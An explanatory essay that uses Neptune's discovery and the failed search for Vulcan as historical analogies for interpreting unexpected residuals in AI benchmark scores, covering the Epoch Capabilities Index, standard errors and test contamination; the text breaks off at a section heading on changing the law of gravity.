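# Neptune, Vulcan and Mercury as precedents for explaining unexpected AI evaluation results

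## What a residual is and what can be changed to remove it

A residual is the observed value of a quantity minus the value a model predicts. A large, persistent residual means that either the prediction or the observation is wrong. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus strayed from its predicted path, and the search for a reason led to Neptune, a planet nobody had yet identified. They also found that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than theory predicted. Some astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it does not exist. The discrepancy disappeared only when Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity replaced Isaac Newton's law of gravitation.

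People who test artificial intelligence (AI) also have residuals to explain, because some AI systems do much better or worse on a test than statistical models predict. An evaluator can suppose that the statistical model leaves out something real, as calculations of Uranus's orbit left out Neptune. The evaluator can also look for a fault in the test or change the formula that links ability to score. The choice matters because the same surprising result might come from a new skill or from leaked answers.

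### Scores and the abilities behind them

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of questions or tasks and an agreed way of marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage that a system gets right. Researchers often report scores as if they were abilities, which Kearns (2026) criticises in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Users want to know whether a system can do mathematics, but its score on one set of mathematics problems is only evidence about that. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

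Nobody observes an ability directly. Evaluators infer it from scores, much as psychologists infer intelligence from test results, and statisticians call a variable of this kind a latent factor. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, give the standard equation. In words, it is:

result = baseline + (loading × factor) + residual

The loading measures how strongly the result depends on the factor. A model with several factors has a loading for each. A factor that accounts for most of what many tests have in common is called a general factor. AI scores are correlated enough to make a general factor plausible. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the systems in exactly the same order. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different subject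 categories. But a factor is only a pattern in the scores, and naming it requires interpretation. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a proxy for the size of the systems.

### The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turned the idea of a general factor into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of capability that Epoch AI built from 41 benchmarks. It rests on a response law, meaning a formula for the score that a given ability should produce on a test of given difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as a logistic function, which traces an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1:

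expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the system's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both in ECI points. The benchmark's slope, α, sets how quickly the expected score rises as C passes D, and e is a constant, approximately 2.718. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at 150.

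The slope determines how quickly a benchmark's expected score rises with ECI. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A system with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At an ECI of 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

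Epoch AI sets two of these numbers by hand to anchor the scale. A fitting procedure estimates all the other capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing values that bring the predicted scores close to the real ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) published the first version, which used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. Residuals remain because each estimate affects many predictions. Raising a system's capability to match one surprising score would also raise its predicted score on every other benchmark it took, and lowering the benchmark's difficulty would raise the predicted score of every other system that took it. In the 2025 fit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, while several Claude systems did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

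### Ruling out chance

Suppose the formula predicts that a system will score 60% on a benchmark of 100 questions, and the system scores 75%. The residual is +15 points. Even if the formula were exactly right, the score would vary by chance, depending on which questions were included and which answers the system happened to give. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error. For questions marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the proportion correct and n is the number of questions. With the predicted p of 0.60 and n of 100, the standard error is 0.049, or 4.9 points, so the residual is about three standard errors. Under a normal distribution, chance alone produces a gap of at least three standard errors in either direction about 0.27% of the time.

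Evaluators usually have a table of scores, and a residual this large is weaker evidence there than it would be for a single score. Twelve systems on forty benchmarks make 480 scores, and 0.27% of 480 is about 1.3, so an evaluator should expect one or two residuals this large even if nothing needs explaining. If the scores vary independently, there is a 73% chance of at least one. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the table to 5% requires a threshold of about 3.9 standard errors, which here is 19 points, so the 15-point residual would fall short.

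The largest residual in a noisy table also usually overstates the real discrepancy, because chance helped make it the largest. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect on leaderboards. Among 173 systems tested on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, two tied for first place with 79.2%, and correcting for selection lowered their scores to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the correction.

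The standard error can be too small. Miller's formula assumes that the questions are independent, but many tests ask several questions about the same passage. On the reading benchmark DROP, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. The same adjustment in the example would widen 4.9 points to about 15, and the residual would be unremarkable. The ranges are also less reliable for short tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations with 100 questions in which ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

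Running the test again and getting 75 again doesn't settle the matter either. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from a system answering the same question differently on different attempts and noise from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the first but can't correct for a lucky set of questions, so a fresh set of the same kind is a better check. Xu and colleagues did something close to this by ranking systems on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. Before any correction, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.4 points on average across their benchmarks.

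The same 15-point residual looks less unusual when compared with the formula's typical miss, which is itself larger than sampling luck would explain. Ho and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0098, so a typical miss is about 10 points. If the misses follow a bell curve, roughly one score in eight lies 15 points or more from its prediction, or about 60 in a table of 480. Many of those misses are probably real, in the sense that new questions would reproduce them. They come from small differences between systems and tests that a one-number scale leaves out. A residual can therefore be too large to attribute to sampling luck and still too common to need a special explanation. Epoch AI's current method accounts for this by estimating a separate amount of scatter for each benchmark.

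Researchers have to rule out chance first, because any explanation of a residual will seem to work if the residual was going to vanish anyway.

### Three ways to remove a real residual

Suppose the 15 points survive on fresh questions. The evaluator now has three things to change.

One way to remove a residual is to add a real cause that the model left out, keeping the response law and the score unchanged. Going from 60% to 75% doubles the odds of a right answer from 1.5 to 1 to 3 to 1, which adds 0.69 to the exponent in the ECI formula. That equals 8.7 extra ECI points on a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, or 3.3 with ARC-AGI's, and the addition applies only to this system on this benchmark. The missing cause might be a specialised skill, or it might be contamination, meaning that the system's training data included test questions or answers. Neptune was an addition of this kind, as is the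 second dimension in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a borderline pattern of strength on some tasks and weakness on others that a single scale misses.

Another thing that can be changed is the test. Suppose a bug in the grading program had passed fifteen wrong answers. Correct grading lowers the score to 60 and the residual to zero, without changing the formula or adding a new cause. Kearns lists human errors in the answer labels among the known distortions of this sort. A fault in the test produces a residual when it affects some systems more than others, as a wrong answer key does when it penalises only the systems good enough to find the right answer. If a bad question lowers every system's score by the same amount, the fitting procedure treats the benchmark as harder and leaves no residual.

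The last thing an evaluator can change is the response law. The ECI curve starts at 0%, but as Ho and colleagues note, a system that guesses at random on four-option questions will get about 25%. An evaluator could use a curve that rises from 25% to 100% instead. If the other fitted numbers stayed the same, a prediction of 60% would become 70%, and the residual would fall from 15 points to 5, about one standard error. The evaluator could also change the curve's shape. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about equally well, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores against 86.4% for the S-curve. The S-curve is therefore a reasonable choice, but not one the data require.

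The advice to "revise the measurement model" is ambiguous because it can mean either repairing the test or changing the response law. The measurement model is everything an evaluator assumes in getting from ability to score, so it includes the response law as well as the questions, the answer key, the grading and the test conditions. (Hardy and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the factor model itself, and in their usage adding a factor is also a revision.) Repairing the test changes the observed score, whereas changing the response law changes only the prediction subtracted from it.

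General relativity explained Mercury's orbit by replacing a law of motion, and the observations that had troubled astronomers remained valid. Mercury is therefore a precedent for an evaluator who wants to replace the response law, but not for one who suspects the answer key. The second evaluator needs a different example, and the history of science has many.

In practice the distinction is not always clear. If a tenth of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a perfect system will score about 90%. The evaluator can correct the answers, or keep them and use a curve that levels off at 90%. Either change will improve predictions for strong systems, but only correcting the answers gives the next evaluator a better test.

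### Where the comparison is weak

Newton's law was a claim about how bodies move, and it had succeeded for well over a century before Mercury's orbit was found not to fit it. The ECI's response law is a curve that Ho and colleagues chose for simplicity. They write that the assumption behind it, that one number can capture a system's capability, "is of course not the case". An exception to this curve is much less significant than an exception to Newton's law, and we lose much less by replacing it.

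Astronomers also agreed on what a planet's position meant, even if they disagreed about what caused it, but evaluators don't agree on what "reasoning" or "general capability" means. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025) describes the concepts involved as abstract and often contested, closer to those of the social sciences. Two evaluators looking at the same residual may therefore disagree about whether the test measured the right thing.

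Planets follow stable laws, and their orbits don't depend on how astronomers measure them. People make both AI systems and the tests for them, and Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes their systems look more capable than they are. An evaluation may therefore be measuring how developers responded to the benchmark.

Finally, astronomers could follow the same Mercury for decades, but developers replace AI systems every few months, and most benchmarks reach their ceiling within years or even months of release. Epoch AI also refits the ECI whenever new results come in, so a system's value can shift even if nobody has tested it again. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* records that a Bayesian method has replaced the index's earlier statistical one. Such changes alone can make a residual grow or shrink between two versions of the index, so anyone comparing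 residuals from different dates should first compute both with the same fit.

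## How Uranus's residuals led to Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in March 1781. Astronomers later found that four earlier observers had recorded it nineteen times between 1690 and 1771, mistaking it for a star. These old sightings were valuable because Uranus takes 84 years to go round the Sun, so by 1820 astronomers had knowingly followed it for less than half an orbit.

The French astronomer Alexis Bouvard tried to combine the old and new observations in tables of Uranus's motion, which he published in 1821. He allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, the only known planets large enough to matter, but could not find an orbit that fit everything. Urbain Le Verrier, who later took up the problem, quoted Bouvard's account of the dilemma in *Recherches sur les mouvements de la planète Herschel (dite Uranus)*. An orbit fitted to all the observations matched the old ones tolerably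 but missed the modern ones by more than their precision allowed, while an orbit fitted to the modern ones alone missed the old ones badly. Bouvard kept the forty years of modern observations and discarded the rest. He left it to later astronomers to decide whether the old observations were inaccurate or whether "some foreign and unperceived action" had disturbed the planet.

The new tables soon failed too. By 1832 Uranus was about 30 arcseconds from its predicted place (Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo, 2024, *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited*). In 1837 George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, reported that the errors were growing fast. By 1845 the tables matched current observations no better than they matched the observations Bouvard had discarded.

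### The explanations astronomers considered

Bouvard suspected that the residuals came from errors in the old observations, which would be like a faulty test in an AI evaluation. That explanation became less convincing once modern observations also departed from the tables. Le Verrier also thought it implausible that observers such as John Flamsteed and James Bradley had made such large errors.

Other astronomers proposed physical causes that the calculations had left out, and *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) describes how these ideas fared. One proposal was that a comet had struck Uranus around the time the planet was discovered. A collision would explain a break between the old and new observations, but Uranus should then have settled into a new orbit, and the errors kept changing. Another was that a resisting medium in space exerted a steady drag on the planet. A third was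 that a massive undiscovered moon pulled Uranus back and forth over each of the moon's short orbits. Neither the medium nor the moon could explain why the errors rose and fell over decades in more than a century of observations.

The remaining explanations were an unseen planet or a failure of Newton's law of gravity. Under that law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and Uranus was the most distant planet on which anyone could test it. Le Verrier would consider changing the law only after every other explanation had failed. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, quotes his reason: astronomers had blamed gravitation for unexplained motions before, and closer study had always shown that the law was not at fault. He was relying on the law's record, and nothing in the Uranus data directly supported his argument. Le Verrier later reasoned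 the same way about Mercury and was wrong.

*Evidence and Elimination* (2025) draws on the physicist E. T. Jaynes to give a Bayesian case for a planet. In this account, the residuals favoured a new planet so strongly that its existence was virtually certain before anyone saw it. But a Bayes factor only compares how well two stated hypotheses predict the data. If those hypotheses are a planet and random error, even an enormous factor does not count against a modified law of gravity that also predicts a slow drift. A more practical weakness of the modified law in 1846 was that nobody had worked it out. Le Verrier complained that none of the earlier hypotheses about Uranus rested on rigorous calculation.

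### Calculating the unseen planet

François Arago, director of the Paris Observatory, persuaded Le Verrier to take up Uranus in the summer of 1845. Le Verrier began by recalculating the effects of Jupiter and Saturn, and presented the results to the French Academy of Sciences on 10 November. These effects had to be accurate because both planets disturb Uranus far more than Neptune does. In simulations by Rodríguez-Moris and Docobo, their effects exceed one degree, or 3,600 arcseconds, whereas the unexplained discrepancy in Uranus's position was roughly 100 arcseconds. An error of 3% in the known effects could have produced a discrepancy of that size. Le Verrier found that earlier work had neglected some terms. Including them reduced the error for 1845 but left it well above the error of observation. He also reworked the old sightings and chose 262 modern observations to compare with the theory.

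The remaining error had a clear pattern over time. *Validation*, part of a modern computer reconstruction of the problem, calculates Uranus's path from 1781 to 1846 without Neptune's gravity and compares it with 66 yearly positions. The typical (root-mean-square) error is 31.5 arcseconds. The correlation between one year's residual and the next is 0.90, whereas random errors would give a correlation of about zero.

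This pattern also gave clues about where an unseen planet would be. Uranus moves faster than any planet farther out, so it eventually overtakes the outer planet. The outer planet's pull speeds Uranus up before it passes and slows it down afterwards. Uranus overtook Neptune in about 1822, in the middle of the modern observations, so astronomers had seen both the speeding up and the slowing down.

In his second memoir, on 1 June 1846, Le Verrier argued that the planet must lie well beyond Uranus. He assumed that it moved in the plane of the Earth's orbit, as the other planets roughly do. He still needed a distance, because a heavy planet far away can have nearly the same effect on Uranus as a lighter one closer in. He took a starting value from Bode's law, a numerical pattern with no theoretical basis that had nevertheless fitted Uranus:

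distance from the Sun = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

The distances are in astronomical units (AU), where one AU is the Earth's average distance from the Sun. Setting n to 6 gives 19.6 AU for Uranus, close to the true 19.2. Setting n to 7 gives 38.8 AU for the next planet. Le Verrier assumed nearly the same distance, twice that of Uranus.

He could then work backwards by calculating how Uranus should move for any trial planet and comparing the result with the observations. He looked for the mass, position and orbit that minimized the remaining errors. He had to adjust the orbit of Uranus at the same time, because the other planet had influenced every observation of Uranus, so any orbit fitted to them had already absorbed part of the disturbance. Krajnović reports that Neptune's pull alone would have shifted Uranus by almost 550 arcseconds, but a slightly different orbit for Uranus cancelled most of this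 in the early 1800s and left only 50 to 100. The ECI has a similar difficulty, since Epoch AI estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together from the same scores.

In June, Le Verrier predicted that the planet would be at a heliocentric longitude of 325° on 1 January 1847, with an error of perhaps 10°. Heliocentric longitude is a planet's direction as seen from the Sun, in degrees around the plane of the Earth's orbit. On 31 August he gave a complete orbit, with a refined distance, and revised the longitude to 326°32′. With this planet included, the residuals fell to a few arcseconds for both the old and new observations. The old observations that Bouvard had discarded were therefore good data and some of the best evidence for the planet.

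John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician, had been working on the same problem since 1843 and also used Bode's law for his first estimate of the planet's distance. According to the traditional account, he gave a predicted position to Airy and to James Challis, director of the Cambridge Observatory, in the autumn of 1845. Airy had found that the tables were wrong about Uranus's distance from the Sun as well as its direction, and he asked Adams whether the new planet would explain both errors. This was a fair test because a real planet would have to affect both distance and direction. Adams did not reply. Airy asked Le Verrier the same question in June 1846, and the answer convinced Airy that the planet was real, according to MacTutor's *Mathematical discovery of planets*.

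### The search

Le Verrier's hypothesis had an advantage over the others because astronomers could use it to decide where to point a telescope. On 18 September he wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September and began looking that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. Le Verrier had predicted that the planet would show a small disc, but they could not find one. D'Arrest then suggested using the observatory's new star charts, one of which covered the area. Galle read out the positions of the stars while d'Arrest checked them against the chart, until they reached one that was not on it and that had moved by the following night.

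Laskar gives the observed longitude as 327°24′, which is 52 arcminutes from the prediction and less than twice the apparent width of the Moon.

Challis also had a prediction when he began searching on 29 July, but he recorded Neptune in August without recognising it. When he compared his lists of stars from two nights, he stopped at the 39th star, and Neptune was the 49th. According to the American Physical Society (APS), Adams produced six different solutions in 1845 and 1846, and some of them sent Challis to the wrong part of the sky. Historians traditionally divided the credit between Le Verrier and Adams, but a reassessment in Scientific American concludes that Adams deserves none for the discovery.

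### The right direction and the wrong orbit

The planet Galle found did not follow the orbit Le Verrier had calculated. The figures below come from Krajnović and from *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019). Eccentricity measures how far an orbit departs from a circle, which has an eccentricity of zero.

| | Le Verrier | Adams | Neptune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the Sun (AU) | 36.15 | 37.25 | 30.1 |
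| Distance at discovery (AU) | 33 | 32 | 30 |
| Period (years) | 217 | 227 | 165 |
| Eccentricity | 0.108 | 0.121 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Earth = 1) | 36 | 50 | 17 |

Le Verrier had also stated limits for the average distance, between 35.04 and 37.90 AU. The true value was far outside them.

Le Verrier's errors in mass and distance partly cancelled. His estimate of Neptune's mass was 2.1 times too large, but mass divided by distance squared, which governs the strength of the pull, was only about 1.5 times too large. To test how far this trade-off extends, Whitmore (2026), in *The Mass-Distance Degeneracy*, simulated the motion of Uranus, fixed the unseen planet at a series of distances from 26 to 44 AU, and fitted the best mass, eccentricity and longitude for each. Every fitted planet removed more than 98% of the discrepancy. The masses varied elevenfold, but the longitudes stayed within about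 16° of the true value. Changing the mass can make up for a wrong distance but not for a wrong direction, because the direction determines when the pull on Uranus changes from forward to backward.

*Bayesian Inference for Neptune's Orbit*, from the same project, puts ranges on these quantities. The simulation places a planet at 30.07 AU, adds errors of 2 arcseconds to 66 yearly positions of Uranus, and finds which planets are consistent with the result. The central 68% of the probability covers:

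- distances from 28.4 to 32.1 AU, or about 6% either way
- masses from 17 to 29 Earths, or about 25% either way
- longitudes in 1781 from 127° to 135°, or about 4° either way

These ranges are too narrow for 1846, because the simulation treats Uranus's starting position and speed as known, while Le Verrier had to estimate them. Still, 36 AU is well outside the range for distance, so the trade-off with mass is probably only part of the explanation. Starting from Bode's law also pushed his estimate outwards.

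A second run, on the actual positions of Uranus, gave an average distance of 48 AU, with a 68% range of 46.5 to 49.5, and an eccentricity of 0.44. The fit looked good, with leftover errors of about 2 arcseconds, but the model was too simple, partly because it fixed the orientation of Neptune's orbit. The narrow range didn't account for that simplification. Le Verrier's limits may have failed in a similar way. Even so, following this very elongated orbit forward by Kepler's laws puts the planet about 28 AU from the Sun in September 1846, in a direction within a few degrees of where Galle saw Neptune.

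### Was the discovery an accident?

Sears Cook Walker, of the US Naval Observatory, found that a French astronomer had recorded Neptune as a star in May 1795. This gave him half a century of motion, from which he calculated a nearly circular orbit about 30 AU from the Sun. Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician at Harvard, confirmed the result and declared that Neptune was not the planet the analysis had pointed to and that its discovery was "a happy accident".

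Besides listing the prediction's numerical errors, Peirce argued that finding a planet near the predicted spot was luck because the theory described the wrong kind of disturbance. Neptune completes about one orbit for every two of Uranus, so Uranus overtakes it in nearly the same part of the sky each time and the disturbances build up. A planet with Le Verrier's predicted period of 217 years would complete about two orbits for every five of Uranus, so its long-term effect would be different. In 1848 the French physicist Jacques Babinet proposed yet another planet, beyond Neptune, to account for the difference between the predicted planet and the real one.

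Le Verrier replied that Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus only between 1812 and 1842, so the observations could be expected to show little beyond where Neptune was in those years. He admitted placing Neptune a little too far away and making it a little too big. But he said his predicted planet had stayed within seven and a half degrees of Neptune's direction for 80 years. The predicted planet was also closer to Neptune than the average distances suggest, because its eccentric orbit brought it in to 33 AU when Neptune was discovered.

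This answers the charge that the predicted direction was lucky, but the prediction would not have stayed useful for long. A simple estimate in Whitmore's *Legacy and Refinements* (2026) finds that the predicted and real planets would have moved a further 26° apart within fifty years because their periods differed. Peirce was right about the orbit, and also right that Le Verrier's stated limits excluded the planet Galle had found.

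Peirce later resolved his doubt about whether Neptune was disturbing Uranus at all. In October 1846 the English astronomer William Lassell discovered Neptune's moon Triton, whose motion let astronomers measure Neptune's mass without using Uranus. The mass was about half of Le Verrier's figure. Peirce recalculated the disturbance with this mass and Walker's orbit, and found that Neptune did account for the motion of Uranus. The calculation also fitted Flamsteed's sighting of 1690, which had given both Le Verrier and Adams their largest error. Peirce's result showed that the planet Galle had found near the predicted place was heavy enough, and in the right orbit, to have caused the residuals.

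## How Mercury's residual led to Vulcan and then to general relativity

Le Verrier had worked on Mercury before he took up Uranus. Astronomers had never been able to predict the planet's motion well. In 1786 Jérôme Lalande's tables put a transit, a passage of Mercury across the face of the Sun, 53 minutes too early. According to *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016), all but one of the astronomers in Paris gave up watching before it happened. Le Verrier's own prediction for the transit of May 1845 was off by only 16 seconds, but he still stopped the printing of his tables because of the error.

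Part of the difficulty was that astronomers observe Mercury from the Earth, so a mistake in the Earth's calculated motion looks like a mistake in Mercury's. Le Verrier therefore reworked the theory of the Earth's motion before he returned to Mercury. His new analysis of Mercury, published in 1859, still left a small discrepancy.

### How large the discrepancy was

The perihelion is the point of a planet's orbit closest to the Sun. If Mercury and a perfectly round Sun were alone, Newton's law would keep Mercury's perihelion in the same direction for ever. The pull of the other planets makes the whole ellipse turn slowly, so the perihelion advances. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, reproduce a breakdown of the advance by the twentieth-century astronomer G. M. Clemence:

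| Contribution | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Total advance seen from the Earth | 5,599.7 |
| Slow wobble of the Earth's axis | 5,025.6 |
| Pull of Venus | 277.9 |
| Pull of Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Pull of the Earth | 90.0 |
| Pull of Saturn, Mars, Uranus and Neptune | 10.0 |
| Unexplained remainder | 42.6 |

The largest part of the observed advance of Mercury's perihelion comes from the Earth's axis, which wobbles once in about 26,000 years and shifts the direction from which astronomers measure angles. Without that effect, the perihelion advances by 574 arcseconds per century, and the known planets account for all but 43. At that rate, the remainder would take more than 8,000 years to turn the orbit by one degree, but its uncertainty is only 0.94 arcseconds per century, so chance can't explain it.

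In 1859 Le Verrier attributed 527 arcseconds per century of the motion of Mercury's perihelion to the other planets and found another 38 that he could not explain. His best evidence was 21 transit observations made between 1697 and 1848, because the moment when Mercury touches the edge of the Sun fixes its position precisely. The old theory left errors of several minutes, and in the argument Laskar quotes, Le Verrier did not believe that observers as experienced as Lalande and Cassini had made them. When he added 38 arcseconds per century to the perihelion's motion, the theory matched every transit to within a second, and most to within half a second.

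Transits happen only in May and November, so they show Mercury in just two parts of its orbit. A slow change in the orbit's shape could have produced some of the same errors. Le Verrier assumed that there was no unexplained change of this kind, and he justified this assumption with 397 other observations from Paris, according to *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011). The American astronomer Simon Newcomb repeated the analysis in 1882, using transits up to 1881. He found an unexplained advance of 42.95 arcseconds, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, which was larger than Le Verrier's value.

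### Le Verrier's case for unseen matter

Le Verrier first considered whether he had the wrong mass for a known planet. Venus has no moon, so astronomers could estimate its mass only from its effects on other planets. It causes about half of the advance in Mercury's perihelion that is due to other planets, so making it about a tenth heavier would remove most of the discrepancy. But a heavier Venus would also change the Earth's axial tilt faster than astronomers observed. Le Verrier trusted those observations and concluded that something unknown was acting on Mercury.

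Unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit would avoid this problem, since it would disturb Mercury much more than Venus or the Earth. The closer the matter was to the Sun, the more of it was needed, because extra matter at the Sun's centre would only strengthen the Sun's pull without turning Mercury's orbit. Matter circling the Sun turns the orbit by an amount roughly proportional to its mass times the square of its distance from the Sun, so a planet at half the distance would have to be four times as heavy. A simplified calculation in *The Mercury Puzzle* gives this ratio for planets at 0.10 and 0.20 AU.

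Le Verrier found that a planet at 0.17 AU, a little under half of Mercury's distance from the Sun, would need about as much mass as Mercury. He immediately saw that astronomers should have noticed such a bright object during total eclipses and when it crossed the Sun. Placing it closer to the Sun, where glare might hide it, would not help much. At half the distance, it would need four times the mass and, at the same density, would have about 2.5 times the area facing the Sun. Sunlight there would be four times as strong, so the planet would be roughly ten times as bright. Le Verrier therefore thought a ring of small bodies was more likely than a single planet.

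Mercury's residual also revealed much less about its possible cause than Uranus's had. Mercury's perihelion turned at a steady rate, which constrained a combination of the proposed planet's mass and distance. But the rate had no rise and fall that could show where the planet was on its orbit, so Le Verrier could not tell anyone where to point a telescope on a particular night. An evaluator with one surprising average score has a similar problem, because causes of many different kinds and sizes could produce the same average.

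### Sightings that seemed to confirm Vulcan

Le Verrier published his proposal in September 1859. In December he received a letter from Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer who had been looking for small planets crossing the Sun. Lescarbault wrote that on 26 March he had seen a black dot, about a quarter of Mercury's apparent width, take 1 hour 17 minutes to cross the Sun. He had missed the start of the crossing and worked out its time afterwards, and he had broken off to see a patient. His watch had no second hand, so he counted seconds with a pendulum. Thomas Levenson describes the observation in PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*.

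Le Verrier arrived at Lescarbault's house unannounced on 31 December, questioned him for about an hour and left convinced. He reported the discovery to the French Academy of Sciences on 2 January 1860, and by February the planet was called Vulcan. Assuming a nearly circular orbit, he calculated that it went round the Sun in just under 20 days and should cross the Sun's face two to four times a year.

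Even if Lescarbault had seen a planet, it was too small to explain the residual. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) finds that a Vulcan with a seventeenth of Mercury's mass could not produce the advance. The best-fitting planet would need 1.6 times Mercury's mass, about 27 times the mass of that Vulcan. Lescarbault's object failed the kind of check that Neptune had passed when Peirce showed that it had the right mass and orbit to disturb Uranus. The astronomer Emmanuel Liais also contradicted the sighting, reporting that he had been watching the Sun from Brazil at the same moment and had seen nothing unusual. Sheehan and Misch, however, describe him as hostile to Le Verrier.

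Other astronomers searched old records for earlier sightings. Wolf, a sunspot specialist in Zurich, found 21 candidates. J. C. R. Radau combined two of them with Lescarbault's observation and predicted a transit between 29 March and 7 April 1860. Observers in Australia and India watched for it, and those in Madras checked every few minutes, but nobody saw it. Most supporters of Vulcan concluded that the calculated orbit was wrong and kept looking for the planet.

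In 1876 an astronomer named Heinrich Weber reported from China that he had seen a dark circle on the Sun on 4 April. According to PBS, Wolf told Le Verrier that the time since Lescarbault's observation was exactly 148 times a period Wolf had calculated years before. The match was weaker evidence than it sounds. The interval was 6,219 days, so Wolf's period was about 42 days, more than twice the one Le Verrier had calculated for Lescarbault's planet. Also, over 148 orbits, adjusting a 42-day period by at most three and a half hours would have made it fit any date Weber might have reported. Photographs taken at Greenwich then showed that Weber's object was a sunspot.

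Le Verrier chose five old sightings that might have been of the same planet and used them to predict a transit in early October 1876. When it did not occur, he suggested that Vulcan's orbit was more steeply tilted than he had assumed, which would make transits rarer. He died in September 1877, still believing that Vulcan existed.

The most impressive sightings came during the eclipse of 29 July 1878, which crossed the western United States. James Craig Watson, who had discovered many asteroids, had memorised the stars near the Sun's expected position. In less than three minutes of darkness, he noticed two reddish objects and was sure that at least one was not a known star. His telescope lacked graduated circles for reading positions, so he marked the objects' positions in pencil on cardboard discs. Lewis Swift, who had discovered comets and was observing from Denver, also reported an unknown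 star near the Sun. Watson thought that the two reports agreed.

Watson's and Swift's observations stopped agreeing when the two men corrected their positions. Watson now believed that both of his objects were planets, but neither matched what Swift described, so together they had found either four new planets or none. Watson's rival Christian Peters argued that Watson's pencil marks, made hurriedly in dim light, could easily have been far enough off that he had seen two ordinary stars in the constellation Cancer. Sheehan and Misch find this more convincing than Watson's claims.

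### What the failed searches ruled out

The failed searches counted heavily against Vulcan because a planet massive enough to move Mercury's perihelion should have been easy to see. Benjamin Gould, an American pioneer of astronomical photography, took 42 photographs of the Sun's surroundings during the eclipse of August 1869 and examined many of the roughly 400 taken by others. He estimated that the planet should look about as bright as the North Star. His equipment could record objects as faint as the naked eye can see, but he found no planet.

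A failed search is stronger evidence against an object the more likely the search was to find it if it existed. Suppose an astronomer thinks Vulcan has a 50% chance of existing and that a search would have a 90% chance of finding it if it did. If the search fails, the probability that Vulcan exists falls to about 9%, and a second independent failure lowers it to about 1%. If the same search had a 5% chance of revealing a swarm of small bodies, its failure would lower the probability of the swarm only from 50% to 49%.

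Yvon Villarceau, of the French Academy, wrote in objection to Gould that some arrangements of asteroids could move Mercury's perihelion without appearing in photographs. Later eclipse searches set limits on how large those asteroids could be. In 1908 astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California photographed the sky around the eclipsed Sun from an island in the Pacific, using cameras built for the purpose. They recorded 300 stars down to magnitude 9 and identified every one.

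Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. Fainter objects have larger magnitudes, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. Gould's planet would have had a magnitude of about 2, so the Lick photographs could show objects about 630 times fainter. At the same distance, density and reflectivity, a body that faint would have less than 1/15,000 of the planet's mass. The photographs could therefore have missed a swarm of the same total mass only if it contained more than 15,000 bodies. By the same reasoning, Watson's first object, which he put at magnitude 4.5, would have had about a thirtieth of the mass required.

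The German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger proposed that Mercury's residual came from clouds of particles around the Sun, too small for any camera to resolve. He suggested that these clouds might also cause the zodiacal light, a faint glow that appears after sunset or before dawn. The proposal satisfied Newcomb that Newton's law could still be correct. The zodiacal light was real, but nobody had separately measured the mass of the material behind it, so Seeliger could choose a mass that fit Mercury's residual.

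*Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis*, a cosmology paper that uses Mercury as a historical example, notes that a ring of dust or asteroids would also have disturbed the orbits of Mercury and Venus in ways that conflicted with observations. Le Verrier had rejected a heavier Venus for a similar reason, since an extra mass that explains one motion also changes others that astronomers can check. In 1915 Erwin Freundlich, a German astronomer who worked with Einstein, published a criticism of Seeliger's explanation.

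### Changing the law of gravity

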